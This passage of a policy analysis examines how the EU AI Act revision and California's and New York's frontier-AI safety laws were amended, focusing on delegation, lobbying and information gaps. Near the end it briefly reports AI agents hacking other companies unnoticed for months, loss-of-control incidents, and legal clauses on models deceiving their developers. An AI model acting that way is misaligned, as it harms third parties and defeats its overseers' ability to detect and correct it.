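People who use a system break the ban only if they use it to make such material. The preamble lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning training data, training a model to refuse requests and filtering its output. Under the preamble, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the likelihood of abuse in the particular case. Regulators will need technical knowledge to apply this test, since the state of the art changes and suppliers know more than regulators about how often their filters fail.

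Several governments worried about adding bans so late. Finland warned that the bans would push adoption closer to August 2026, and Belgium supported their aim but did not want them to delay the omnibus. Ireland supported a ban but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.

### A power that appeared in the final deal

Parliament and the Council disagreed most about regulated products. The AI Act divides the EU's product laws into two lists. Products on list A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, must meet both their own safety law and all of the Act's high-risk duties. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products on list B, such as cars and aircraft. The EU instead writes corresponding requirements into each sector's own rules.

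Parliament wanted to move all twelve laws on list A to list B. It said that overlapping requirements raised companies' costs without adding protection. The Council preferred to keep the lists and have the Commission explain how companies could combine the two sets of procedures. In the working table, a related clause is marked as technical and ready for agreement except for the question of lists A and B.

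The compromise moved only machinery to list B. It also created a power that was in neither institution's position. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts specifying where companies may limit their duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act. These articles cover risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and the responsibilities of suppliers, importers and distributors. Companies may limit a duty only if the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well and the limit does not reduce the Act's overall level of protection.

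Legislators may have delegated this question partly because it is technical. It requires comparing each product law with each AI Act duty, which Commission staff who work on those laws can do better than negotiators in a late meeting. But the timing suggests that disagreement mattered more. The power appeared only when the two sides needed a compromise, and it covers the subject they had found hardest. The simple model's account of deadlock fits this, except that legislators also required the Commission not to lower the level of protection and gave it a deadline.

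It is hard to determine whether another law gives "equivalent" protection. A medical device law, for example, may require a manufacturer to control risks to patients without mentioning bias in training data. Whether its general rules protect patients equally well against a biased diagnostic tool is partly a legal question and partly a judgement about how inspectors apply those rules. The Commission will make that judgement first, and its view is likely to be influential because few legislators will be able to repeat the comparison.

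The machinery compromise instead requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery rules. The additions must reflect the AI Act's main high-risk requirements and apply by 2 August 2028, when the duties on other products start.

The deal also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI in a product is high-risk. AI that solely improves convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. Parliament had proposed a similar exclusion. Manufacturers will usually be the first to decide whether the AI in their products is a safety component.

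### The AI Office in its own revision

The AI Office advised on the amendments but also had a stake in them. It is part of the Commission, which proposed them, and the proposal expanded the Office's authority. Legislators knew the proposal came from the Commission and could take that stake into account.

Under the 2024 Act, the AI Office could supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it, as OpenAI has with ChatGPT. The Commission proposed to make the Office the only supervisor of such systems. The Office would also supervise AI in very large online platforms and search engines, which the Commission already oversees under another law. Central supervision prevents 27 national authorities from reaching different conclusions about the same chatbot, and the Office already sees the developer's documents about the underlying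 model.

Both legislatures accepted the idea but limited it, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*. Under the final law, national authorities keep control of AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and of some systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions supply. The Council also extended the Office's authority to models and systems from different companies in the same corporate group, so that a developer cannot avoid central supervision by using a subsidiary.

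The law also lets the AI Office request documents from a company or order it to provide them, inspect its premises, and order it to give access to an AI system and explain the system. A company that resists may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. Suppliers of high-risk systems under the Office's supervision must report serious incidents directly to the Office, which passes the information to national authorities.

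These powers narrow the information gap between the AI Office and developers but may widen the one between the Office and legislators, because the Office will receive evidence that members of Parliament do not see. The Office must publish its decisions on fines and binding commitments, with the company's name and any penalty, while protecting confidential information. It does not have to publish incident reports. Legislators will therefore learn more about cases that end in a decision than about those the Office closes without one or never opens.

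A supervisor needs staff to use such powers, and as the simple model implies, the powers are worth much less if it cannot afford to learn how to use them. Parliament asked for enough people, money and equipment. The final law requires that the AI Office receive "adequate resources" but leaves the EU's budget procedure unaffected, so the actual amount depends on later budgets. In the preamble, legislators ask for enough permanent staff with technical expertise but set no number.

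### The evidence behind the proposal

The Commission's guidelines normally call for an impact assessment before it proposes a law with significant effects. For an assessment, staff compare several options, estimate who would gain and lose, and send the study to a review board. Instead, the omnibus came with a staff working document that set out the problems companies and others had reported and estimated what the changes would save. The Commission judged the amendments too targeted and technical to need a full assessment.

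Critics objected that a delay to high-risk duties is a policy choice. An estimate of companies' savings does not include the harm to people whom a hiring system rejects unfairly during those 16 months. The negotiations also showed that legislators could have kept the original date, fixed a new one, let the Commission choose the date, or asked it to write common specifications to replace the missing standards. An impact assessment could have compared these options and might have explained why 16 months was better than a shorter delay.

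The Commission's best defence was urgency, because an assessment can take many months and, by November 2025, the duties were due to apply in less than nine months. But the missing standards had been due that April, so the Commission could have started earlier.

In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared earlier urgent proposals on companies' sustainability duties, farm policy and migrant smuggling. She criticised the Commission for departing from its usual procedures without adequately justifying the urgency. The Commission had replied that its guidelines allow exceptions for urgent matters. The finding did not cover the AI omnibus and does not show that the Commission broke its rules in preparing it. It is relevant only as evidence that the Commission had recently used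 the same justification elsewhere.

While members of the European Parliament were preparing their position, the European Parliamentary Research Service published a briefing on the proposal. The Service noted that most stakeholders had welcomed the wider digital package, but warned that simplification could upset the balance negotiators had struck in the original Act. The briefing gave members an independent summary of the dispute, although a short briefing cannot replace an estimate of each option's effects.

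The staff working document could not have assessed the provisions that legislators added later, including the bans, the transfer of machinery and the power to limit duties on products. Under a 2016 agreement between the three institutions, Parliament and the Council assess the effects of their own substantial amendments when they consider it appropriate and necessary. Because this leaves the choice to the negotiators, an assessment is least likely when they are in a hurry, which is also when they are most likely to invent a new compromise.

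### Industry pressure and the August deadline

In July 2025, before the Commission proposed a delay, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause. The standards had already missed their original deadline by then, so their lateness alone cannot explain why the Commission changed its mind by November. Further delays to the standards or pressure from companies may have persuaded it, but the public documents do not show which.

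Industry influence on the revision had mixed results. Companies gained the delay, a weaker literacy duty, shorter registration entries and a narrower definition of safety components, and machinery manufacturers are no longer subject to the full regime. But the delay was shorter than the two years that company heads had requested, and the law added bans and stronger supervision. It also requires a company to share documents and technical access with anyone who turns its AI system into a high-risk one, unless the company had clearly ruled out such a use. Breaking that rule can now lead to a fine.

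Product manufacturers seem to have gained more than developers of frontier models, whose main duties stayed the same. The maximum fines did not change, but slightly larger firms now get the lower cap that small companies already had. Industry influence would explain the loosening well, but not why legislators strengthened the supervisor of the largest AI companies. Even that change is not clear evidence against those companies' influence, because some of them may have welcomed a single EU supervisor.

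The August deadline explains the speed of the amendments better than information or lobbying does. Inside Privacy attributed the pace to intense pressure to finish in time. If Parliament and the Council had failed to agree, the duties on sensitive uses would have started without standards and, in some countries, without an authority to enforce them. Neither wanted this, so both had a reason to accept compromises they might otherwise have studied for longer. The deadline also gave any group with enough votes a chance to attach a request to a bill that had to pass. The deepfake bans and the product compromise both entered the bill this way.

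Information still mattered, because the case for a delay would have been much weaker if the standards had been on time. But it did not determine the length of the delay or most of the other changes. The deadline also made it harder for legislators to get better information, since governments had eight days to comment on a long technical text and negotiators had six weeks to reconcile two positions.

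The same problem could return in 2027 if the standards are still unfinished a few months before the duties begin. Companies could again argue for more time, and legislators would again have to ask how much time companies need. Because the law now fixes the dates, the Commission cannot postpone them itself, and any further delay would require another amending regulation.

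## California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold itself, unless Parliament or the Council blocks the change. California's legislators tried to give a state body similar power over the state's threshold in SB 1047 and SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Legislators removed this power from SB 53 a week before the Assembly passed it, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

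### SB 1047 and its regulator

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised the bill in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed written safety protocols, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

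The first version of SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. Amendments in August 2024 removed the division but kept a smaller Board of Frontier Models under the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), the department's parent agency. The board would have had to approve regulations updating the definition of a covered model before they took effect, according to the bill text on Legiplex, a legislative tracking site.

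In his veto message, Newsom wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. He agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, but rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He thus justified the veto partly by a lack of information.

### The governor's working group

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he formed a group of academics to supply that information, CalMatters reported. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and released its final report on 17 June.

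The group found that developers know the most about their own models, and recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would disclose how they manage risks, report serious incidents and let whistleblowers speak freely. Outsiders would check the companies' claims, because the group thought developers alone could not fully understand their technology's risks. The group advised using compute thresholds at most as a first filter. It also warned against rules based on a company's size, since small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. Legislators, it said, should be able to later replace whatever measure they chose.

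The Governor of California (2025) thanked the experts who "responded to my call". He had set the group's task and would decide whether to sign any bill based on its report, so legislators had reason to ask whether the report would simply justify his veto. In some respects it supported the veto by favouring disclosure over technical mandates. But it also called third-party assessment essential, an awkward conclusion for a governor who had just rejected a bill with compulsory audits. Under the simple model, advice deserves more trust when it goes against the interest of the person who commissioned it.

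Legislators could also read the whole report, whereas an agency's technical assistance usually reaches only the staffer who asked for it. The report's weakness was its generality. It endorsed no bill, so both sponsors and opponents of SB 53 could quote it in their letters, and the group did not have to judge the specific amendments that followed. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. His move does not show that the 2025 report was biased, but it illustrates how few people a state can ask about frontier models who do not end up working for a developer.

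### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate passed that version 37–0 on 28 May 2025. Senator Scott Wiener added the safety duties in July, three weeks after the working group reported, and credited the group's recommendations in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

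The Assembly's privacy committee heard the expanded bill on 16 July. In an earlier analysis, *SB 53* (2025), its consultants, the permanent staff who analyse bills for members, had compared the text with the working group's report and found gaps. Wiener agreed to amendments that mostly made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish the thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous, say whether they could shut it down, warn the authorities within 24 hours of an imminent danger to life and, from 2030, hire independent auditors every year. The committee approved the bill 10–0.

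On 5 September legislators amended the bill again, this time mostly in the other direction. The table compares the committee's July version with the enacted law.

| Outcome | Provision | July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | Same |
| Kept | Deadlines for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same |
| Kept | CalCompute | Plan for a public cluster | Same |
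| Narrowed | Safety framework | Published "in specific detail", including whether the developer can shut a model down | Published description of the developer's approach, with no duty to mention shutdown |
| Narrowed | Revenue line for the full duties | $100 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Narrowed | Reportable incidents | Any unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters); loss of control that causes death, injury or property loss | Both only if someone dies or is injured |
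| Narrowed | Whistleblower protection | Employees, and contractors and advisers who work on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Narrowed | Assessments of risk from a developer's internal use of its models | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Narrowed | Largest fine | $10 million for a repeated, knowing and dangerous violation | $1 million |
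| Handed to an agency | Whether a federal rule can stand in for the state's | No provision | The Office of Emergency Services may accept an equivalent or stricter one |
| Deleted | Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Deleted | Power to redefine "large developer" by regulation | Attorney General | None |
| Deleted | Report when a model first reaches a danger threshold | Within 15 days | None |
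| Added | Review of three definitions | None | Yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
| Added | Basic duties for developers below the revenue line | None | Short public report on each model, and incident reports |

Legislators used the working group's advice selectively when they set the revenue threshold. In July, the consultants cited the group's view that compute alone was an imperfect test and proposed adding a company's revenue, a kind of measure the group had cautioned against. The $100 million figure came from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing. In September, legislators raised the threshold to $500 million, and the committee's analysis contains no technical reason for the new number. Legislators partly addressed the group's concern about small companies by giving lighter duties to every developer above the compute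 threshold, whatever its revenue.

Deleting the audits is harder to explain as a response to expert advice. Commenters on the working group's draft had warned that there were too few qualified auditors, and the July amendment addressed this by delaying the audits until 2030. Nothing in the September analysis suggests that four years was too short. The consultants noted that the deleted audits were consistent with the group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

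A smaller cut affects what outsiders can learn from evaluators such as METR. The July version of the bill would have required developers to disclose how much access they gave an outside evaluator before release, and any limits on what the evaluator could tell the public or officials. The enacted law requires them to disclose only the extent to which evaluators were involved, so whether readers learn about a redaction clause depends on what the evaluator negotiated.

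Late amendments similarly narrowed who qualifies for the whistleblower protections, a change Winshell (2025) criticizes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The new protections do not cover an engineer outside the safety team who notices a danger, or a contractor who tests models. California's general labour law still protects employees who report a breach of the law, but the working group had pointed out that releasing a dangerous model may break a company's policy without breaking any law.

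### Advice in place of a power

The deleted power would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. If the Attorney General decided that smaller or less advanced developers posed a catastrophic risk, however, the office would have had to propose a solution to the Legislature rather than extend the law to them itself. This closely resembles the simple model's delegation with a ceiling, since the agency could have adjusted the law freely up to a set limit.

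Under the final law, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" and recommends changes to the Legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department has to consider five things, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.14* (2025):

- thresholds in international standards and federal law, following any federal definition that is consistent with the California law's purposes
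- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell early, before they train or release a model, that the law will cover them
- how simple the test is to apply
- whether people other than the developer can verify the result

The last item addresses the information gap directly, because legislators have to rely on the developer if only the developer can check whether a definition is met. The department may also suggest measures other than compute and revenue, such as a model's capabilities. The committee's consultants expected this to matter because better training methods may let developers build a dangerous model with less compute.

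But the department can only advise. A definition changes only if a legislator introduces a bill, both chambers pass it and the governor signs it. California statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January, so a recommendation made at the start of 2027 would usually change the law in January 2028 at the earliest. New York's legislators, who later brought their own law close to California's text, left more to an agency.

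In the simple model, the legislature does better by delegating with a good ceiling than by taking advice. That result assumes that the agency knows much more than the legislature, which was doubtful here. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected in July to letting bodies "without subject matter expertise" redefine the law's scope. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) partly supports them, reporting that the Attorney General's department had asked for eight staff to carry out the whole bill (attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries) and money for outside consultants.

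The Department of Technology is not an obvious improvement. It usually approves and oversees the state's own IT projects, and the Senate's analysis lists no cost for the department's new task. Gailmard and Patty's argument about expertise implies that a department that can only advise also has less reason to build up knowledge. The trade groups' other objection was stronger. They argued that the Legislature should decide whom the law covers, and that the July text did not require the Attorney General to review the evidence every year. The final law meets both points but makes updates slower.

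As of August 2026, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's online list of agency reports, showed no filing of the first report, which was not yet due. The AI safety laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 deal with auditors and verification bodies and do not address the department's review of the three definitions.

### What legislators could see

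California's legislators had better public documents than most members of Congress get. The July analysis runs to more than fifty pages. It explains how frontier models work and what might go wrong, quotes the working group and the veto message at length, shows each proposed change in the bill's text, and prints letters from both sides. Members could use it to check arguments against their sources. For example, the Chamber of Progress, a trade group, attacked a $100 million threshold for computing costs that had been in SB 1047 but was not in SB 53. SB 53 had only a compute threshold, to which the committee was adding a revenue threshold.

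The consultants had no evidence of their own about models, however, and relied on published reports, news articles and the documents that developers release with their models. Members also got the least help with the biggest changes to the text. The September amendments went into print on a Friday, the committee met the following Thursday and the Assembly voted the next day. The privacy committee's September analysis warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

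The analysis for senators, who still had to vote on the Assembly's changes, was partly out of date. Its summary describes the Department of Technology's new role correctly, but the analysis also quotes Wiener's office and the bill's sponsors praising the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions, a power legislators had already deleted. The cost estimate is still based on the Attorney General's staff reviewing incident reports, although the amended bill sent those reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The Senate committees had all voted by 23 May, before the bill contained any safety duties.

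Once the law was in force, legislators would need to know how it was working. Under the July version of the bill, only the Attorney General would have seen incident reports, and the consultants warned that this "asymmetry in knowledge" could lead decision-makers to overlook serious risks. Wiener agreed to add yearly public summaries. The final law requires the Office of Emergency Services to summarise incidents and the Attorney General to summarise whistleblowers' reports, both from 1 January 2027.

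These summaries are anonymous and aggregated, and they must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a summary that hides which company had an incident may be too vague to show what went wrong. The two offices may send individual reports to the Legislature but are not required to. The Legislature also exempted the reports from the state's public records law, so journalists cannot get them through records requests.

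Legislators will see even less about models that companies use internally. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from this use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Neither the yearly reports nor the power to forward reports covers these summaries. Yet the consultants thought the most serious risks might appear before a model's release.

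CalCompute could eventually reduce legislators' reliance on developers, because university researchers lack the computing power to study AI at the scale companies do. It stayed in the legislation through every amendment from SB 1047 onwards, but so far it is only a planning exercise. GovOps has until 1 January 2027 to deliver a plan, and *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* listed no plan in August 2026.

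### Who wanted the September changes

The September analysis lists thirteen ways legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Many match requests in the trade groups' July letter. Legislators largely granted the groups' requests to merge overlapping definitions and to exclude publicly available information and federal operations. They did not add the intent test the groups wanted for punishing false statements, but the law now excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. On whistleblowers, legislators went further than the letter had asked. The groups had objected to classing contractors as employees but suggested a separate term that would cover both, whereas the amendments dropped contractors altogether. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology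 industry.

Some of these requests had merit. The July text used three overlapping terms for danger, and a definition that counts information anyone can find with a search engine does not isolate the risk that AI adds. The working group had also recommended a test of added risk. But no agency or outside evaluator appears to have checked the groups' claims about cost, and deleting the audits and reducing the fines had nothing to do with definitions.

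The trade groups asked for 60 days to correct violations, more flexible deadlines for incident reports, and a law that focused on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. They got none of these and still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported it, writing that it would "formalize practices" that the company and many of its competitors already followed. This helps explain why the bill kept the duty to publish a safety framework, which added little work for the largest developers, but dropped the yearly audit, which would have been new to them.

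Wiener did not seem short of votes, so lobbying alone does not explain why he accepted the cuts. The privacy committee had unanimously approved the version with audits. But he had no assurance that Newsom would sign the bill, and legislators had not overridden Newsom's veto of Wiener's SB 1047 a year earlier. The September analysis mentions no threat of a second veto, but after the first, Newsom hardly needed to make one.

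Two other facts suggest the governor's influence. First, the September amendments moved incident reports and the review of definitions from the Attorney General, whom voters elect separately, to offices in the governor's administration. There was also a practical case for moving the reports, since the July consultants had asked whether the Attorney General could respond quickly to an emergency. Second, SB 53 still has the main fault Newsom found in SB 1047. It applies only to the largest models, and it puts its heaviest duties on the richest companies. Newsom may have signed SB 53 because it had lighter duties and smaller fines and created no new regulator.

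The July amendments look much more like the effect of information. They followed a published report, the consultants quoted the passages they relied on, and some changes added duties while others spared small companies. The September changes fit industry pressure better, and they were probably adopted because Wiener needed the governor's signature. The public documents don't completely separate industry pressure from the governor's own concerns, since a governor worried about innovation and an industry complaining about costs will often ask for the same cuts.

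### Deleted ideas return

In 2026 legislators and the governor returned to several provisions they had dropped. SB 813 sets up certification for independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety. Technology trade associations opposed it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for them. The Senate Judiciary Committee had examined this plan in *AB 1405* (2025). Newsom signed both bills in September 2026.

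Later that month Newsom ordered GovOps to study four possible amendments to the state's AI safety laws. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) covers placing verification organisations inside developers' labs, having those organisations check safety frameworks, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and widening the definition of a reportable incident. Newsom cited AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases without anyone noticing for months.

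Newsom wanted the definition of an incident to cover the loss-of-control incidents that large developers had recently disclosed. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, so that clause doesn't cover a model that breaks into another company's systems and injures nobody. Such a break-in might still count under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers. The July 2025 wording, before the definition was narrowed, included property loss and could have covered some of these break-ins.

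GovOps consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, and its report came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

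The evidence for an information effect is stronger here than in September 2025. The proposals followed known incidents, addressed the weaknesses those incidents exposed and would tighten the law. But the information may not have come from the reporting system that legislators had built. Newsom's order refers to "revelations" and mentions no incident report filed under SB 53, and the companies had disclosed some of the hacking themselves.

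*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law as a way to produce evidence for later rules. It argues that the state still needs to strengthen independent evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents. Cuéllar co-wrote the report, and another co-author now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. That office may gain some of the expertise that the Legislature has to borrow.

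As in 2025, the experts reported to the governor. The order directed GovOps to send its recommendations to his office, although only the Legislature can enact them.

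## New York and Colorado: leaving technical terms to an agency

California's legislators let a state body recommend changes to whom their frontier law covers, but not make them. New York and Colorado gave agencies more power when they rewrote their AI laws in the first half of 2026. New York gave rulemaking power to its financial regulator, and Colorado gave it to its Attorney General. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) deals with frontier models that might contribute to a catastrophe, while Colorado's law deals with automated decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan.

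### What New York's legislators cut themselves

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Bores's memo on the original bill listed four things AI labs should do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The bill the Legislature passed in June 2025 included only two of the four.

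The March 2025 text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, show the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted report. Its whistleblower section would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees, even if the danger they reported broke no law.

Bores said his office believed that the state's Labor Law already covered most or all of the conduct in the whistleblower section. Any legislator could check that by reading the Labor Law. MultiState gives no comparable reason why legislators dropped the audits, which they did at about the time California's working group was calling independent assessment essential. MultiState expects safety advocates to press for audits again. Illinois will also have an AI law, SB 315, from 2027, according to Chip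 Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

The June bill also dropped a less noticed requirement that developers report their computing costs for training to the Attorney General each year. The March bill had included it because it set fines as a percentage of those costs, while the June bill set fines in dollars. The report would also have helped the state see which developers the law covered.

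### The governor's terms

Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2025 to act on the bill. She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its entire text with California's law, then negotiated a compromise with Bores. Hochul often negotiates chapter amendments instead of vetoing a bill (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She uses them more than any previous governor, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*.

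Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators pass the agreed changes, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Legislators introduced the chapter amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment repealed the entire June text and replaced it.

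| Outcome | Provision | June 2025 bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | Same, plus 24 hours if an incident threatens lives |
| Narrowed | Reportable incidents | Four kinds of event that show an increased risk of critical harm, and critical harm itself | Mostly events that kill or injure someone, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
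| Narrowed | Largest fines | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Narrowed | Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if they cost more than $5 million to train | Not covered as such |
| Handed to an agency | Further reporting duties | None | The new office may add them by regulation |
| Deleted | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | None |
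| Deleted | Test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Yes | None |
| Deleted | State officials' right to see the safety plan with almost nothing blacked out | On request | Developers keep the full text for five years, with no stated right of access |
| Added | Registration and fees for large developers | None | Registration every two years, and a share of the office's costs |
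| Added | Basic duties for developers with less revenue | None | Short public report on each model, and incident reports |

Hochul objected in her signing memo that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her complaint had some basis, because the June bill required "appropriate safeguards" against "unreasonable risk" and a developer could not have known how a court would read those words.

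But the amendment removed the release ban rather than making it more specific, and developers now have to describe and assess catastrophic risks instead. Vagueness also doesn't explain the tenfold cut in fines, since $10 million is as specific as $1 million. The test-record requirement was among the more concrete duties in the bill. It would have let an outside expert check a developer's results, and the final law has no equivalent.

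The amendment tightened a few points. The law now covers risks to more than 50 people, while the June bill's threshold was 100, and every developer above the compute threshold must report incidents. But the clause on fines applies only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that spends $200 million training a model and has $50 million in annual revenue would have had every duty in the June bill. Under the final law it has only the basic duties, and the Attorney General can't seek fines against it.

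Legislators had about nine weeks between the amendment's introduction and its final vote, much longer than California's Assembly had in September 2025. They also had unusual formal power, because the June text was due to take effect in mid-March, ninety days after Hochul signed it. By rejecting the amendment, they could in principle have kept their own stricter bill as law. They passed the amendment anyway. If a governor could not rely on legislators' promises to pass agreed amendments, she would probably go back to vetoing bills, and legislators have good reason to avoid that.

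### Wording borrowed from California

Most of the technical wording in New York's RAISE Act came from California's legislature. The two states' laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors claim one improvement over California's law, that developers must describe their safety plans "in detail". This wording restores part of a phrase that California's legislators had weakened.

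A legislature can acquire expertise with little effort by copying another state's law. New York's legislators could read the long analyses by California's committee consultants and the working group's report behind them, and developers had already prepared to follow California's text. Hochul said the result was "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", Government Technology reported.

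The legislators also copied choices that nobody had tested, including California's $500 million revenue line and its narrowed definition of an incident.

The June bill's definition of an incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the event clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. That wording could well have covered the hacking by AI agents that developers disclosed in the summer of 2026. The final law, like California's, does not cover break-ins that injure nobody. New York's legislators gave up the broader wording about four months before those disclosures. Their own bill had anticipated such events, so they did not need an agency to tell them that these were possible.

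New York departed most clearly from California by giving developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The clock starts when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A first report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may send more later but does not have to. The state therefore learns of incidents quickly but gets few details at first, and it may receive few reports because the law defines incidents narrowly.

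### A financial regulator for frontier models

The June bill sent incident reports to the Attorney General, whom voters elect separately from the governor, and to the state's homeland security division. The final law sends them to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which is part of the governor's administration. California's September 2025 amendments made a similar change. DFS normally supervises banks and insurers, but the law gives it direct authority over AI developers that have nothing to do with finance, as Alston & Bird (2026) points out. The department's best qualification is almost a decade of regulating cybersecurity.

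The office may adopt regulations to implement the law "as needed", and it may consider new reporting or publication duties, for example on what a developer must disclose after an incident or whether the developer must send the state its safety framework. California's law gives its agencies no such broad power. New York's office could therefore use regulations to restore some of the information that the amendment removed. It can also decide what large developers must tell it when they register, which might include how much computing power they use.

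The office does not appear able to change which developers the law covers. The statute fixes the compute threshold, 10^26 operations, and the revenue threshold, and the office can only recommend changes in a yearly report, starting in January 2028. New York delegated decisions about what developers must disclose but, like California, kept decisions about scope for the Legislature. This division makes sense if the office's main advantage is that it sees the reports, but it makes the compute threshold as slow to update as California's.

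The yearly report goes to the governor, the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the chair and senior minority member of one committee in each. As in California, its information about incidents must be anonymous and aggregated, and the incident reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law. The quarterly summaries of risks from models that developers use internally are also exempt. The office may include whatever it considers relevant to safety, so it could tell legislators something about internal use, but it doesn't have to.

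Other governments may learn more than New York's legislators do. The office may give other public bodies its incident reports and risk summaries, which stay confidential when shared. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing them with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. A regulator outside finance would have had to build such a channel.

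Large developers fund the office through proportionate fees, so its budget does not depend entirely on the Legislature's yearly decisions. This funding and its power to make rules give the office more means and more reason to build expertise than California's Department of Technology has, but it still has to recruit specialists. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Hochul announced the hire on 21 September 2026. The new deputy director, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. He has the right background for enforcing disclosure rules, but the office will also need people who can judge a developer's test results.

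Hochul said at the same event that the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch". The office would have difficulty imposing one by regulation, because its power is to implement the statute, which contains no duty to be able to shut a model down. A legislator who wants that duty will probably have to propose a bill.

### Colorado's 2024 law and the attempts to change it

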